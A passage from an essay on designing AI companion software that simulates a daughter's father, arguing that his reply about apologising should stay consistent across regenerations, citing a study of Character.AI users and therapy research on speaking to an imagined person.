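The daughter may not accept the first refusal. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts about Character.AI, describes users who swipe for a new answer, delete messages or edit a word out "until it gets the hint". They were often fixing real mistakes, such as a character who had forgotten who he was. But the same controls let someone reject a faithful answer until a kinder one appears. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being an apology, there is a 65% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10).

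The software should decide once whether the father apologises, save that decision outside the conversation, and apply it to every new version of the reply. Otherwise the daughter learns that he gives in on the third request, and she will have got her apology by wearing him down. If she edits his reply into an apology herself, she'll at least know that she wrote it.

Sending the same paragraph three times would be cold, so the wording should change even though the answer doesn't:

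> My answer is the same, and I know it isn't the one you want. I could keep rewording it, but I'd still be working from the same messages.

The answer should change if she gives the software new evidence, such as a letter in which he admitted hitting her. It can also change if she knowingly asks for an imagined scene, but it shouldn't change just because she asks more insistently.

By the third refusal, she has heard a lot about what her father did or didn't say and has said very little herself. In the therapy studies, clients who told the imagined person what they had needed from that person tended to do better, and she can do that without an apology from him. The software could ask what she wanted him to understand about those years, or what she needed from him at the time. "How does that make you feel?" is too general to help much. The software could also offer her a blank page addressed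 to him and let her decide whether to keep it. Once she starts to write, it shouldn't answer as her father or praise her for opening up.
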